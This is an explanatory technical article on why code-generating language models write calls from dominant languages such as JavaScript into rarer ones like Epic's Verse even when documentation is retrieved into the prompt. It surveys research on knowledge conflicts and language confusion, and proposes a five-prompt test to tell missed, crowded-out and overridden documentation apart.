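# Why code-generating language models fall back on a dominant programming language despite retrieved documentation

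## What happens when a code model ignores the documentation it was given

A code-generating language model writes source code from a request in ordinary English. Such models learn from very large collections of existing code, in which a few dominant programming languages, including JavaScript and Python, make up a large share. When someone asks for code in a rarer language, a model may fall back on the conventions of a dominant one and call functions that the rarer language does not have. Developers try to prevent this by putting the rarer language's documentation into the prompt, but the model sometimes makes the same mistake even when the prompt includes the correct page.

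### A button press in Verse

Here is a constructed example; no actual model wrote the faulty half of it. Verse is Epic Games' programming language for people who build their own games inside Fortnite. They place ready-made objects called devices, such as buttons and item spawners, and write Verse code to make them interact. Suppose a developer wants a button that works only once, so that the first press switches it off. The prompt contains this request and the right page of documentation, Epic Games' *Coding Device Interactions in Verse*. A correct answer looks like this:

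```
using { /Fortnite.com/Devices }
using { /Verse.org/Simulation }

one_time_button := class(creative_device):

    @editable
    DoorBell:button_device = button_device{}

    OnBegin<override>()<suspends>:void=
        DoorBell.InteractedWithEvent.Subscribe(OnFirstPress)

    OnFirstPress(Agent:agent):void=
        DoorBell.Disable()
```

The `Subscribe` line is the important one. `DoorBell` is the button, `InteractedWithEvent` is the event that the button signals when a player uses it, and `Subscribe` registers a function, called a handler, to run each time that happens. Epic's guide has the same pattern and specifies that a handler for this event must take one parameter of type `agent`, Verse's term for a player or a non-player character. The remaining names match the reference page, Epic Games' *button device*, which lists `InteractedWithEvent` as the button's only data member and `Disable`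 among its functions.

Now suppose that the model gets everything right as far as `OnBegin` and then continues like this:

```
    OnBegin<override>()<suspends>:void=
        DoorBell.addEventListener("click", () => {
            DoorBell.Disable()
        })
```

This is how a web programmer would do it. MDN's *Introduction to events*, a beginners' lesson on JavaScript, teaches almost exactly this form, in which `addEventListener` takes a string that names the event and a function to call when the event happens. Both versions specify the same button, event and action. But Verse has a compiler, which translates source code into instructions a computer can execute and accepts only names and forms that the language defines.

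Nearly all the trouble is in the line that calls `addEventListener`. The button has no member of that name, so the compiler cannot resolve the call. Apart from the names, the error message would probably resemble "Unknown member Subscribe in event(tuple())", which a programmer quotes in the forum thread *Making a public custom event and subscribing*. Calling `addEventListener` on the button's event would also fail because, according to Epic Games, the interface that lets code subscribe to events has only one function, `Subscribe`. The string `"click"` serves no purpose either, because a Verse event is a member of the device and the programmer refers to it by name.

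The generated code then uses `() => { ... }`, a lambda, which is a function written in place without a name. *Functions*, a chapter of a book on the Verse language, says that Verse does not yet support lambdas written with `=>` and recommends nested named functions instead. Verse does use the arrow to pair keys with values in a table, which makes the mistake easier to overlook. In the forum thread *Anonymous Functions*, a programmer asks for lambdas specifically for event callbacks and is told that they are planned. Even if Epic adds them, this one will still be wrong because its empty parentheses leave no place for the `agent` that the event passes.

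The next line, `DoorBell.Disable()`, is valid Verse. The last line only closes the brackets, and Verse allows curly braces around a block of code. Someone who skimmed the snippet would see mostly valid Verse.

The Verse compiler at least makes the failure visible before the program runs. In JavaScript, a call to a missing method causes an error only when the program reaches that line, perhaps while someone is using it. Epic Games' *Verse Glossary* similarly distinguishes compiler errors, which the compiler detects beforehand, from bugs, which appear while the program runs. Verse also looks different enough from JavaScript that a person may notice JavaScript code in a Verse program. Such mistakes are harder to notice in Huawei's ArkTS, which closely resembles TypeScript but follows stricter rules.

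### How a model writes code, and how documentation reaches it

The API (application programming interface) of a language or library is the set of functions, types and parameters it provides. A hallucinated API call is a call to a function, method or parameter that the target language or library lacks. For example, calling `addEventListener` in Verse is a hallucinated API call, because the Verse API for events has `Subscribe` but no `addEventListener`.

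To see how one arises, consider how a model writes. It produces text in small pieces called tokens, each a word, part of a word or a symbol. At every step it computes a probability for each possible next token, given the prompt and everything written so far. The probability of a whole piece of code is the product of these steps:

P(code | prompt) = P(t₁ | prompt) × P(t₂ | prompt, t₁) × … × P(tₙ | prompt, t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

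In the Verse example, the model chooses between Verse and JavaScript immediately after `DoorBell.`. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it gives 70% probability to continuations that begin with `InteractedWithEvent` and 25% to those that begin with `addEventListener`. If the software picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, about a quarter of attempts will continue in JavaScript. If it always picks the most probable token, none will. A single good or bad answer is therefore weak evidence of how the model usually behaves. This choice matters more than any later one because it largely determines what follows. Once the model has written `addEventListener(`, it is very likely to continue with `"click", () => {`, as JavaScript lines usually do, so the stray string and the lambda both result from the earlier choice.

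The probabilities come first from pretraining, in which a training program adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until the model predicts the next token well across an enormous body of text and code. The model's parametric knowledge is what it can produce from those weights alone. The pretraining prior is a narrower term for the probabilities the model gives to possible next pieces of code because of its training, before the documentation in the prompt has any effect.

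A code model can consult a documentation page only if someone or something puts it in the prompt. In *Improve AI code generator's understanding of Verse*, forum user JGameMaker92 complains that ChatGPT and Gemini fail at Verse although they should be able to refer to everything about it online. But training on a page once only adjusts the model's weights slightly and doesn't store the page for later lookup, and a rare language gets few of these adjustments.

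The simplest way to give a model documentation is to put the whole API in the prompt. *MagicItem* (2024), a system in which GPT-4 writes behaviour for objects in a virtual world, did this for the language Cluster Script. The system's designers thought GPT-4 was unlikely to have trained on Cluster Script, since few examples existed online, and the language was still growing. They therefore included its definition files in the prompt, along with the sample code in the comments. The prompt could introduce those files as a JavaScript interface definition, so GPT-4's habits from the dominant language were useful, an advantage that a Verse developer lacks.

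Larger documentation requires selecting relevant passages, and the standard method is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Software first splits the documentation into passages, perhaps a few paragraphs each, and indexes them, usually by converting each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, by recording its keywords, or both. When a request arrives, the software searches the index for the best matches and adds them to the prompt. The model then generates its answer from the request and the passages together. NVIDIA describes assistants for Epic's Unreal game engine that combine documentation retrieval with code generation in this way.

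Documentation inserted into the prompt changes the probabilities of the model's possible next tokens, by a lot or a little. The model still selects each token in the usual way, so it may not follow the documentation.

### Four causes of the same wrong line

At least four different failures could make a RAG system write `addEventListener` into a Verse program, and the developer would see the same bad line in each case.

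The search may have missed the right passage, which can happen even with good documentation. A search for "button" could well return Epic Games' reference page for the button, which gives the event's name and its type, `listenable(payload)`. The page doesn't list `Subscribe` as a member, because it belongs to the event's interface and not to the button. A model with only that page in its prompt has to supply the method name from memory. The index may also be outdated. In version 42.00 of the Fortnite tools, for instance, Epic Games deprecated the vehicle function `GetPassengers()` in favour of `GetOccupants()`, and a system that searches last year's documentation will still find the old name.

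Alternatively, the search may have found the right passage, but the rest of the prompt weakened its influence. Even the right page of Epic's guide covers much besides subscribing: how to cancel a subscription, how to store several in an array, how to wait for an event and how to make two buttons race each other. When the prompt also contains a dozen other passages and an hour of conversation, the one relevant line is a tiny fraction of the text. "Context crowding" is a convenient label for this loss of influence, but it doesn't explain why it happens.

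A model can also use the passage but misapply it. It might write `Subscribe` correctly but give it a handler with no `agent` parameter, or call `Subscribe` on a custom event of a type that does not support it, which is how the programmer in *Making a public custom event and subscribing* got the error quoted above. Such mistakes usually contain recognisable pieces of the documentation. A pure `addEventListener` call contains none, so misapplication is the least likely of the four explanations for it, though a model could misread the guide as describing an alternative to the JavaScript method and mix the two.

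Finally, the pretraining prior may have overridden the passage. In this case, the documentation reached the model and raised the probability of `InteractedWithEvent`, but the large amount of JavaScript in the training data had a stronger effect. Researchers call a contradiction between the prompt and the model's parametric knowledge a knowledge conflict.

Wrong code that looks like JavaScript is not enough to establish an override. The resemblance shows that the code came from training, but not that the documentation was competing with the prior at the time. A model would write the same line if it never received the guide, or if so much other text surrounded the guide that it had no effect, because in both cases only the prior remains. The constructed example stipulates that the right page is in the prompt, which rules out failed retrieval but leaves crowding and override as possible explanations.

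Each cause needs a different fix. Better search helps if the right passage is missing from the prompt, but not if the model overrides a passage it was given. A shorter prompt may help if other text is crowding the passage out. Telling the causes apart takes tests, such as placing the correct passage in the prompt by hand. All four explanations also assume that the documentation is correct, which it may not be. In *Coding Device Interactions Instructions Don't Seem to Work*, a user reports that Epic's own button sample caused a compiler error and blames an apostrophe inside a string.

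### What users report about Epic's assistant

Epic launched the Epic Developer Assistant in beta in 2025 to help people write Verse (Epic Games, *All the big news and announcements from the State of Unreal 2025*, 2025). Complaints on Epic's forums closely match the symptoms described above. These are anecdotes from people who had reason to be annoyed, so they are weak evidence of how often the assistant fails.

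The most instructive example is *Whats wrong with this Verse Code?*, whose poster shares a long program from "the Epic Games AI". The program correctly subscribes to a button with `StartButton.InteractedWithEvent.Subscribe(OnTestStart)`. A few lines later, it tests a value with `if (TestActive == false)`. JavaScript, Python and C++ compare values with a double equals sign, but Verse uses a single one. A reply points out this error four times, along with a badly defined `OnBegin`.

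The assistant got the specialised part right but the elementary part wrong. Training on decades of code that uses `==` may have overridden a Verse manual in the prompt, or the search may have returned a page about buttons and none about comparison, leaving nothing to override. In Epic's guide, the correct `OnBegin` line is just above the `Subscribe` call. If the assistant had that sample in its prompt, it reproduced the `Subscribe` line but got the `OnBegin` line wrong. If it did not, it knew the `Subscribe` pattern from training. The thread does not contain enough information to tell which happened.

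Other reports suggest missing or outdated information. In *AI Assistant*, a user describes an import of `LawlessItems`, a module that is not part of the public Verse API. The poster of *Epic Developer Assistant suddenly old dataset, mass hallucinations* got invented classes when asking about newer features, and the assistant gave v31.20 as the latest build instead of v36.20. Outdated documentation would explain that, but so would outdated training data with no documentation retrieved.

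The same poster saw conversations get worse with each response. So did people in *developer Assistant*, a thread akind1010 started after days of failing to get a simple weapon rotator to work. One of them noticed that the assistant never recovered after about the tenth correction, and that a fresh chat worked better. This is consistent with context crowding, since a fresh chat clears the accumulated text, but it is equally consistent with the model copying its own earlier mistakes because they are now part of the prompt. Another user in the thread is happy with the assistant, and on a normal day runs 10 to 20 sessions and gets good answers to short questions about a single concept. That user guesses that the assistant works from a folder of code snippets plus the digests, which are listings of public functions and types that the Verse compiler generates. Nobody in these threads can confirm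 this without a record of what was in the prompt.

Since August 2026, developers have also been able to connect outside coding agents, such as Claude Code and Codex, to the Fortnite editor. Epic Games' *Unreal MCP is now available in UEFN* (2026) explains that these agents can write Verse, compile it and keep working on the errors until the build succeeds. The build cannot succeed while the code contains an `addEventListener` call, so the agent has to remove any it writes, and the developer may never learn that it wrote one, or why.

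## Why habits from a dominant language can outweigh retrieved documentation

A documentation page can change a model's probabilities a great deal and still leave the JavaScript call more likely than the documented one, because training made the JavaScript call so much more likely to begin with.

### The competition as odds

The odds of the right call against the wrong one are the probability of the right call divided by the probability of the wrong one. Documentation changes them like this:

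odds with documentation = odds without documentation × K

The odds without documentation are the pretraining prior for this choice, and K is the factor by which the documentation multiplies the odds of the right call. The equation only defines K, so it doesn't explain why some pages have a larger K than others. But anyone with access to a model's probabilities can measure K by running the same prompt with and without the page.

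Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition:

ln(odds with documentation) = ln(odds without documentation) + ln K

The unit on this scale is the nat. One nat of evidence multiplies the odds by about 2.7, and five nats multiply them by about 148.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that without documentation a model gives the wrong call a probability of 0.99 and the right call 0.001. The wrong call is 990 times as likely, a gap of 6.9 nats. A documentation page that adds 5 nats in favor of the right call improves its odds 148-fold, but its probability is still only about 13% if these two calls are the only serious candidates. If a short code example that uses the right call adds 3 more nats, the total of 8 nats exceeds the gap, and the right call's probability rises to about 75%.

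But programs usually contain more than one such call. If ten calls each have a 75% chance of being right, and the outcomes are independent, all ten are right only about 6% of the time. For all ten to be right 90% of the time, each call needs about a 99% chance of being right.

| Evidence for the right call | Chance of one right call | Chance of ten right calls |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | practically zero |
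| 5 nats | 13% | about 1 in 700 million |
| 8 nats | 75% | 6% |
| 11.4 nats | 99% | 90% |

These figures assume that the software picks tokens at random according to their probabilities. Software that always picks the most probable token would write the wrong call every time at 5 nats and the right call every time at 8. A developer using it would see the same wrong call with or without a page worth 5 nats, and would conclude that the model had ignored the page, even though the page supplies 5 of the 8 nats that produce the right call. The example also assumes that the two pieces of evidence add up. A code sample that repeats what the page already contains may be worth less than 3 nats once the page is there.

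*Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following* (2026) reports a measured case that uses ordinary words instead of code. The prompt defined "letter" as "mouse", and the model had to complete the sentence "The cat chased the tiny gray". The average probability of "letter" rose from 0% to 59%, while that of "mouse" fell from 18% to 2%. If the 0% is a rounded figure below 0.5%, the instruction shifted the log-odds of "letter" over "mouse" by about 7 nats or more, enough to close the gap in the invented example. But that instruction was unusually direct. A reference page for a Verse button lists the members that exist and would not normally mention `addEventListener`, so its K may well be smaller.

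### Why a wrong call looks confident, and how it spreads

A probability of 0.99 means that a call closely fits the patterns of the training data, given the text before it, not that the function exists. Unlike a compiler, the model does not check the name against the language's definitions. `addEventListener` is very common after a button in the training data, so it can get a high probability even in a language that lacks it. The correct `InteractedWithEvent` is rare and may get a low probability. A tool that flagged low-probability calls for review might therefore flag the correct call and miss the wrong one.

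A wrong call also makes the next one more likely to be wrong, just as `addEventListener` made the stray string and the lambda likely in the Verse example. Errors of this kind therefore tend to cluster, which changes the arithmetic for ten calls. Suppose (the numbers are again invented) that the first call has a 75% chance of being right, and that each later call is right 90% of the time after a right call but only 30% of the time after a wrong one. On average, 75% of calls are still right. But all ten are right in 29% of programs, compared with 6% if the calls were independent, and all ten are wrong in about 1% of programs, compared with roughly one in a million.

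This follows from the way models generate text, but none of the experiments described below measured its size in code.

### The swapped Python names

Python lets a program exchange the names of its own built-in functions, which makes it possible to set a rule in the prompt directly against a very strong habit. Consider this constructed example:

```
len, print = print, len

def show_size(items):
    """Print how many items there are."""
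```

Normally `len` measures length and `print` displays text. The first line swaps the two names, so the correct body is `len(print(items))`, which looks wrong to any Python programmer who has missed that line.

In *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail*, Miceli-Barone, Barez and colleagues (2023) put a swap like this before each of 1,000 functions from public GitHub repositories. They then compared the probabilities that models gave to the original body, which the swap had made incorrect, and to a corrected body with the two names exchanged. Every text-completion model they tested gave the incorrect body the higher probability every time. Random guessing would have been right about half the time, so a score of zero shows a consistent bias towards the familiar code.

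Each prompt contained only the swap line, the start of a function and a description of that function. The rule could not have been missing, and there was hardly any other text to distract from it. The remaining explanation is that learned habits overrode the rule, or perhaps that the model failed to infer what the swap line implies. The comparison magnifies the effect somewhat because the gaps in nats add up across every occurrence of a swapped name in the body.

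In two families of general text models, Meta's OPT and OpenAI's GPT-3, the larger models preferred the wrong body more strongly. This is the best evidence here that a model can become more confident in a wrong call as it gets better at predicting text in general. But Salesforce's CodeGen models, which specialise in code, showed little change with size, and OpenAI's Codex seemed to improve, though only two sizes were tested. When chat models had to choose between the two versions, Anthropic's were right 10–18% of the time and OpenAI's, including GPT-4, less than 4%. In manual trials, hints over several rounds of conversation did not lead ChatGPT or GPT-4 to the correct code.

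Later results are more mixed. *Program Semantic Inequivalence Game with Large Language Models* (Miceli Barone, Belle and Payani, 2025) repeated the multiple-choice test on newer models. GPT-4o mini scored 1.65% and GPT-4.1 nano 2.80%, both slightly worse than the older GPT-3.5 at 3.35%. Prompting the models to reason step by step before answering raised GPT-4.1 nano to 14.35% but GPT-4o mini only to 1.90%. DeepSeek-R1, which was trained to reason at length before answering, scored 94.0% on a tenth of the test set. One plausible reason reasoning helps is that it restates the swap just before the model chooses, which adds evidence for the right answer.

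The 2023 finding has not held for all language models, and extra reasoning can reverse it almost completely. None of the models in either experiment is a leading one today, so the low scores are better evidence of how strong a habit can be than of how often it outweighs retrieved documentation in current models.

### When the whole program comes out in another language

A model's bias toward a dominant language can also affect a whole program. In *Programming Language Confusion*, Moumoula, Nikiema and colleagues (2025) studied how often models answer in a programming language other than the one the task calls for. They ran ten models on six datasets, producing about 75,000 samples in 16 languages. Software identified the language of each answer, with 98.2% accuracy on a validation set, and a parser checked whether the code was syntactically valid in that language.

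On BabelCode, a set of problems in 13 languages, the share of answers in the right language ranged from 74.33% for StarCoder2-15B to 97.60% for Qwen2.5-14B. StarCoder2 specialises in code and Qwen2.5-14B is a general model, so specialising in code did not guarantee answers in the right language. When they answered in the wrong language, five of the ten models used Python most often, four used Java and one used JavaScript. Models also switched between similar languages, for example from C# to Java or from TypeScript to JavaScript.

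Moumoula and colleagues always had the models pick the most probable token, so in each wrong-language answer, the wrong language was more probable than the right one at the point where the two diverged. Over 92% of each model's wrong-language answers on BabelCode were syntactically valid in the language they were written in, but they were less likely to work. Depending on the dataset, 39–76% of StarCoder2's right-language answers ran and passed at least one test, compared with 21–63% of its wrong-language answers.

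A simple remedy, putting explicit keywords for the programming language in the prompt, appeared very effective. On another dataset, HumanEval-XL, whose prompts contained such keywords, seven of the ten models used the right language more than 99% of the time, and StarCoder2 rose to 93.07%. The two datasets contain different problems, and the paper is unclear about how plainly the BabelCode prompts named the language, so the keywords may not account for all of the improvement. But the size of the improvement suggests that naming the language can by itself shift a model's preference by several nats.

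Many people run models on their own computers in a quantised form, which stores the weights with less precision to save memory. When Moumoula and colleagues tested a quantised version of StarCoder2, its share of answers in the right programming language fell from 93.07% to 68.93% on HumanEval-XL and from 74.33% to 51.87% on BabelCode. Someone who chooses a model by its published scores and then runs a quantised copy may get answers in the wrong language far more often than those scores suggest.

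The prompts included no retrieved documentation, and the researchers did not examine the models' probabilities or internal workings. They also could not count cases in which a model mixed two languages within a line or block, although they saw some. The `addEventListener` mistake is this kind of mixing, because the program around it is in Verse. Their rates therefore show how strong a default can be without documentation, but provide little evidence of how often a single call goes wrong in a program otherwise written in the right language.

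### When a related language helps and when it hurts

A model that had never learned Python would almost certainly not do better in a rare language, since it would have to learn loops, sorting and everything else from a handful of programs. Knowledge of one language carries over to another, which helps where the two agree.

Yun, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Language Boundaries*, studied how similarly a model represents different programming languages. They had GPT-4o write matching snippets in 19 languages, covering 21 features such as loops and error handling, and converted the snippets into lists of numbers that represent their content. Grouping the languages by similarity gave six families. Java was grouped with C, C++ and Swift, and Python with Visual Basic and AppleScript. JavaScript was grouped with Rust, Dart, Go, Kotlin and PHP, a family whose members differ widely in how strictly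 they treat types.

They then trained StarCoderBase, a code model, on 1,500 examples in either Java or Python and tested it on four rarer languages. Scores were about 5–20% higher than without this extra training. Java training helped more with Swift and Kotlin, and Python training helped more with AppleScript, broadly as expected from how similar the languages are. But the tests involved summarising code and finding code that matched a description. Neither task requires the model to write valid calls, so a model could improve at both and still use Java methods when writing Swift.

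In another of their experiments, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B translated 164 Python programs into other languages, either directly or through an intermediate one. Direct translations were correct 86.48% of the time on average. Using Go as the intermediate language raised accuracy by about 4 percentage points, but using JavaScript lowered it by 1.34. With JavaScript, accuracy fell most for translations into Java, from 80.49% to 75.00%. Most of the failures through JavaScript were type mismatches. Java code has to specify whether a variable holds a whole number or a decimal, for instance, but JavaScript code does not, so the translation into Java has to supply information that the translation into JavaScript dropped.

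The same problem could make ArkTS a false friend of TypeScript, meaning that it looks similar but follows different rules. This is an extrapolation, because Yun and colleagues did not include either language.

Further training in a dominant language doesn't reliably help with rarer ones either. In *Parallel-SFT*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B on competition problems in one language, using reinforcement learning to reward answers that passed each problem's tests. They then evaluated the model on Go, PHP or Ruby. Training in the evaluation language produced steady gains, but training in a different language produced little improvement on average and sometimes made the model worse.

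Wu and colleagues suggest that models have less to help them connect programming languages than human languages. People write about the same things in every human language, and many web pages contain translations. Programming languages tend to have separate uses, so a machine-learning script in Python rarely has a counterpart in Ruby. To help a model connect them, the researchers trained it on equivalent programs in eight languages before reinforcement learning. This *Parallel-SFT* model then transferred more of what it learned to Go, PHP and Ruby, which were not among the eight. A control model trained on the same eight languages and the same number of programs, but never on the same problem in two languages, generally transferred less.

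The control suggests that the model benefits from seeing what stays the same when the language changes, as well as from seeing more languages. However, the experiments used only one 8-billion-parameter model, and Go, PHP and Ruby are common compared with Verse. They also measured whether programs worked and did not count calls from the wrong language.

### What happens inside the model

Most language models are stacks of layers, each containing attention heads, which bring information from earlier tokens to the position where the model is predicting the next one. Researchers have looked for the heads that determine whether a model's output follows the prompt or its parametric knowledge, mostly by using prompts with facts that contradict what the model has learned.

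*Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (2024) distinguishes attention heads that contribute to the answer the model learned in training (memory heads) from those that contribute to the answer in the prompt (context heads). Each group consists of the top 5% of heads by an importance score, or 60 of the 1,200 heads in GPT-2 XL, an early OpenAI model. In this account, the two answers conflict at the point where the model combines information from both groups. If this account were complete, an engineer could make a model follow its documentation by turning the memory heads down.

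Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, switched off individual attention heads in the model Gemma-2b while it answered questions about capital cities. When a single sentence in the prompt contradicted the model's knowledge, they picked the four heads whose removal most favoured the prompt's answer. When a coherent paragraph made the same false statement, removing two of those four had the opposite effect. Switching off more heads also didn't always have a larger effect. When the aim was to restore the model's own answer, switching off the three most useful heads raised its probability from 3% to 24%, but switching off ten raised it only to 14%. A head's role evidently depends on what else is in the prompt, so a fix that works for a one-line correction might backfire on a full page of documentation.

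Tests of model behavior also show that the balance between prompt and memory shifts easily. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, gave 31 models prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London", followed by a question about Poland's capital. Larger models tended to answer from memory more often. Changing only the wording of the question could shift the rate of answers from memory by up to 95 percentage points. Replacing the one-sentence contradiction with a coherent passage of about 120 tokens made every model give the prompt's answer more often, which suggests that documentation may work better if it explains a call instead of only listing it.

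Other text between the contradiction and the question had less consistent effects. In Pythia-2.8B, 128 tokens about plant cells raised the share of answers that matched the prompt from 29% to 93%, but similar filler lowered it in several other models, by as much as 38.8 points. The share also fell in nearly all sizes of Pythia as true statements about other countries' capitals grew longer. This may be a form of context crowding in which related text does more harm than irrelevant text. In the odds equation, the same page can have a different K in a different prompt.

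Fouilhé and colleagues also estimated which answer was ahead at each layer and found that the two answers separated clearly only in the second half of the network. In a possibly related result, *Parallel-SFT* reports that equivalent programs in different languages had their most similar internal representations in the middle layers, while the first and last layers depended more on each language's syntax. Together, these results suggest that a model may settle what a line should do before it settles which language's name to use. That would explain how `addEventListener` can have the right button, event and action and still be the wrong call. This remains a conjecture for code, because all the work on heads and on conflicts between prompt and memory used facts such as capitals, authors and company headquarters. Such a fact usually has one short answer, whereas a call has to fit into a program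 that may already lean towards one language.

### Is there anything to override?

The word "override" may be too strong for many failures in rare languages. A model has firmly learned what `len` does from countless uses in Python, but its training data probably contains no Verse button with an `addEventListener` method. It may generate one simply because it has learned too little Verse and fills the gap with the closest pattern it has learned. The same may be true of failures in Gleam and MoonBit, two young languages with few public repositories on GitHub.

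Thota, Rafatirad and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Ignore Definitions*, draw a similar distinction between errors that models make on 30 problems about logic and digital circuits. In some, the model reverts to the usual meaning of a symbol that the prompt redefined. In others, which they call assumption injection, the prompt omits a detail and the model makes one up when it should have asked.

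Without documentation, a wrong call can reach a probability of 0.99 whether the model has a firm habit or only a gap in its knowledge, so that probability cannot distinguish the two cases. A difference should appear once the documentation is in the prompt, because filling a gap ought to take less evidence than displacing a firm habit. Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test in *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*. They gave models a small program in a simplified version of C, with formal rules defining every symbol, and had them predict the variables' final values. In one version, familiar operators swapped meanings, so that `+` subtracted and `-` added. In another, characters from the ancient Caucasian Albanian script replaced the familiar symbols. A model has no firm expectations about those characters, so the rules only have to fill a gap.

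The table gives the percentage of correct predictions on the simplest programs, for one of the two notations in which they wrote the rules.

| Model | Usual meanings | Exchanged meanings | New symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 70B, reasoning step by step | 75 | 3 | 56 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen 32B | 93 | 21 | 72 |
| o3-mini | 100 | 41 | 84 |
| GPT-5 mini | 99 | 79 | 94 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 | 97 | 94 |

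Four of these five models did far worse when the rules contradicted a habit than when they only filled a gap in the models' knowledge. Inability to read the rules probably doesn't explain this, because nearly all the models did very well on a separate multiple-choice test of the notation. Thimmaiah and colleagues thus provide good evidence that firm habits cause a problem beyond missing knowledge. Gemini 2.5 Pro mostly avoided this problem on these short programs but not on much longer, automatically generated ones, where its accuracy was 69% with the usual meanings, 49% with new symbols and 26% with exchanged meanings.

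Predicting what a program does is different from writing one, however, and few habits in programming are as strong as the meaning of `+`. For a rare language, the new-symbols column may be the better guide, and its results are fairly hopeful because the rules alone were enough for most of the correct answers. Fouilhé and colleagues found that some of their smaller models seemed to follow the prompt faithfully about who wrote a book. But those models could not name a single author correctly when asked without any contradiction, so they had no correct knowledge to conflict with the prompt.

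A Verse button falls between the two columns. The model may have learned nothing firm about buttons in Verse, but it has learned a strong general pattern for what follows a button in code. The objection is therefore probably right about where many of these errors begin, but it explains less once the correct page is in the prompt, because the page supplies the missing knowledge. If the model reads the page correctly and still writes `addEventListener`, the old pattern must be competing with the page, whether or not the model had learned anything firm about Verse. One way to check is to use probes, small programs that look for signs of a knowledge conflict in a model's internal activity.

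## Finding out whether the documentation was overridden, missed or misread

Probes need access to a model's internal activity, which commercial providers rarely give. A team can still learn a good deal by changing the prompt and counting how many of the resulting programs work. A practical test uses five versions of each prompt. The first contains no documentation, and each later version removes one more possible reason for failure.

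### Five versions of the same prompt

Suppose a team has 100 Verse programming tasks, each with a request in English and automatic tests for the finished program. One task could be to make the button that works only once.

The no-documentation prompt contains the request and the name of the language, Verse. If only the later prompts named Verse, the effect of the name would look like an effect of the documentation.

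The retrieval prompt is the one the team's system already builds. It contains the usual instructions, the conversation so far and any passages the search returns.

For the oracle prompt, someone replaces the lowest-ranked search results with correct passages picked by hand, so that the prompt stays about the same length. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *To See is Not to Master*, supplied the signature and a description of every function that a task required, which is a sensible standard. The passages shouldn't contain a finished solution, or the model only has to copy it. Epic's guide comes close to containing one for the button task.

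The clean prompt keeps the request, the correct passages and any instructions that the program needs in order to run. Everything else goes.

The renamed prompt replaces the API names in the clean prompt with names that a JavaScript programmer would not connect with anything. For example, `button_device` might become `tarn_device`, `InteractedWithEvent` might become `VolkSignal`, and `Subscribe` might become `Attune`. The correct line is then `DoorBell.VolkSignal.Attune(OnFirstPress)`, and a script restores the real names before the compiler runs. The script must also reject any program that already contains the real names. Otherwise a model could ignore the renamed documentation, write `Subscribe` from memory and pass.

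Researchers have renamed whole libraries to imitate a company's private code. *When Language Model Meets Private Library* (2022) converts tasks for pandas, a popular Python library for tables, into tasks for an imaginary library called monkey. *Private-Library-Oriented Code Generation with Large Language Models* (2023) lists the new names, including `ifnull` for `isnull` and `remove_duplicates` for `drop_duplicates`. These names are too close to the originals to use here, because a model's habits with `drop_duplicates` may well carry over to `remove_duplicates`.

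### What the differences show

Here are invented results for the 100 tasks.

| Prompt | Tasks passed | Gain | What the gain estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| No documentation | 10 | | |
| Retrieval | 40 | 30 | Benefit of the current system |
| Oracle | 55 | 15 | Retrieval loss |
| Clean | 70 | 15 | Crowding loss |
| Renamed | 80 | 10 | Loss tied to familiar names |

The 10 passes without documentation do not prove that the model knows the API. Zhang and colleagues found that some tasks in their tests could be solved by writing the library's functionality from scratch. The adoption rate, which is the share of programs that attempt to use the documented API, is therefore worth recording alongside the pass rate.

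The retrieval loss of 15 tasks is how many more tasks the model would solve with perfect search if nothing else changed. It doesn't show why the search failed. Better search might also help more in a shorter prompt, where the right passage competes with less text. Measuring that would take a sixth version with only the retrieved passages.

*Learning from Execution* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports measured scores for the no-documentation, retrieval and oracle prompts. Its 169 tasks use ndonnx, a Python array library released in 2024, so the results concern an unfamiliar library in a familiar language. Qwen3-32B solved 24% of the tasks without documentation, 31% with a basic search and 51% with the required documentation. GLM-4-Plus solved 35%, 27% and 56%. The required documentation raised GLM-4-Plus's score by 21 points, but a team that had tried only the basic search would have concluded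 that documentation makes the model worse. The oracle prompts apparently contained only the required documents, so some of the gain over basic search comes from removing irrelevant results.

In the invented example, removing the other text lets the model solve another 15 tasks. The cause may be the text's length, an outdated passage that contradicted the right one, or an earlier wrong answer that the model copied. Replacing the removed text with unrelated text of the same length can help separate the effect of length from that of content. If the score falls back to about 55, length is the likely cause, and if it stays near 70, the content was the cause. The crowding loss may also be an underestimate, since the removed text could have included something useful, such as a sample of the project's own code.

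Finally, 10 more tasks pass when the names no longer look familiar, although the tasks and rules are the same. This is the test's most direct sign of an override, because the documentation was already in the prompt with nothing to crowd it out. Other experiments support this reasoning. When Miceli-Barone and colleagues swapped functions that are not built into Python, and so are less familiar, GPT-3 models still preferred the wrong code, but less strongly than with built-in functions. *When Names Disappear* (2025) reports that models given a changed problem sometimes produced the output of the original one, but did so much less often, and in many cases not at all, once the familiar names were removed.

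But new names also make a task harder. Nearly all the models in that paper lost at least ten points in some tests when the names changed. In *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics*, Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026) asked open models whether a program would run or break one of the language's rules. The models did especially poorly when familiar operators exchanged meanings and when new symbols replaced them. Each new symbol took one token. This precaution is worth copying because names that split into many tokens lengthen both the prompt and the program.

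Bisharat, Nazari and colleagues (2026) estimated in *ALIAS* how much new names lower scores, as part of a study of memorised answers in TLA+, a language for specifying how a system may behave. They trained models on half of their tasks and tested them on the other half, where memory of the task could not help. Renaming lowered Qwen2.5-Coder-14B's score by 4.9 points and Gemma 4 31B's by 1.3, a drop too small to distinguish from zero. If renaming lowered the score by 5 points in the Verse example, the loss tied to familiar names would be about 15 tasks instead of 10. For the same reason, a gain of zero after renaming would not prove that familiar names do no harm.

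Bisharat and colleagues also show that grading can distort the comparison. The usual checker for their tasks required exact names that many task descriptions didn't mention. Under that checker, renaming cut Claude Opus 4.8's score from 28% to 18%. When they graded the specifications' behavior, regardless of names, the score dropped by only about 3 points. The renamed documentation must therefore state every name that the tests rely on.

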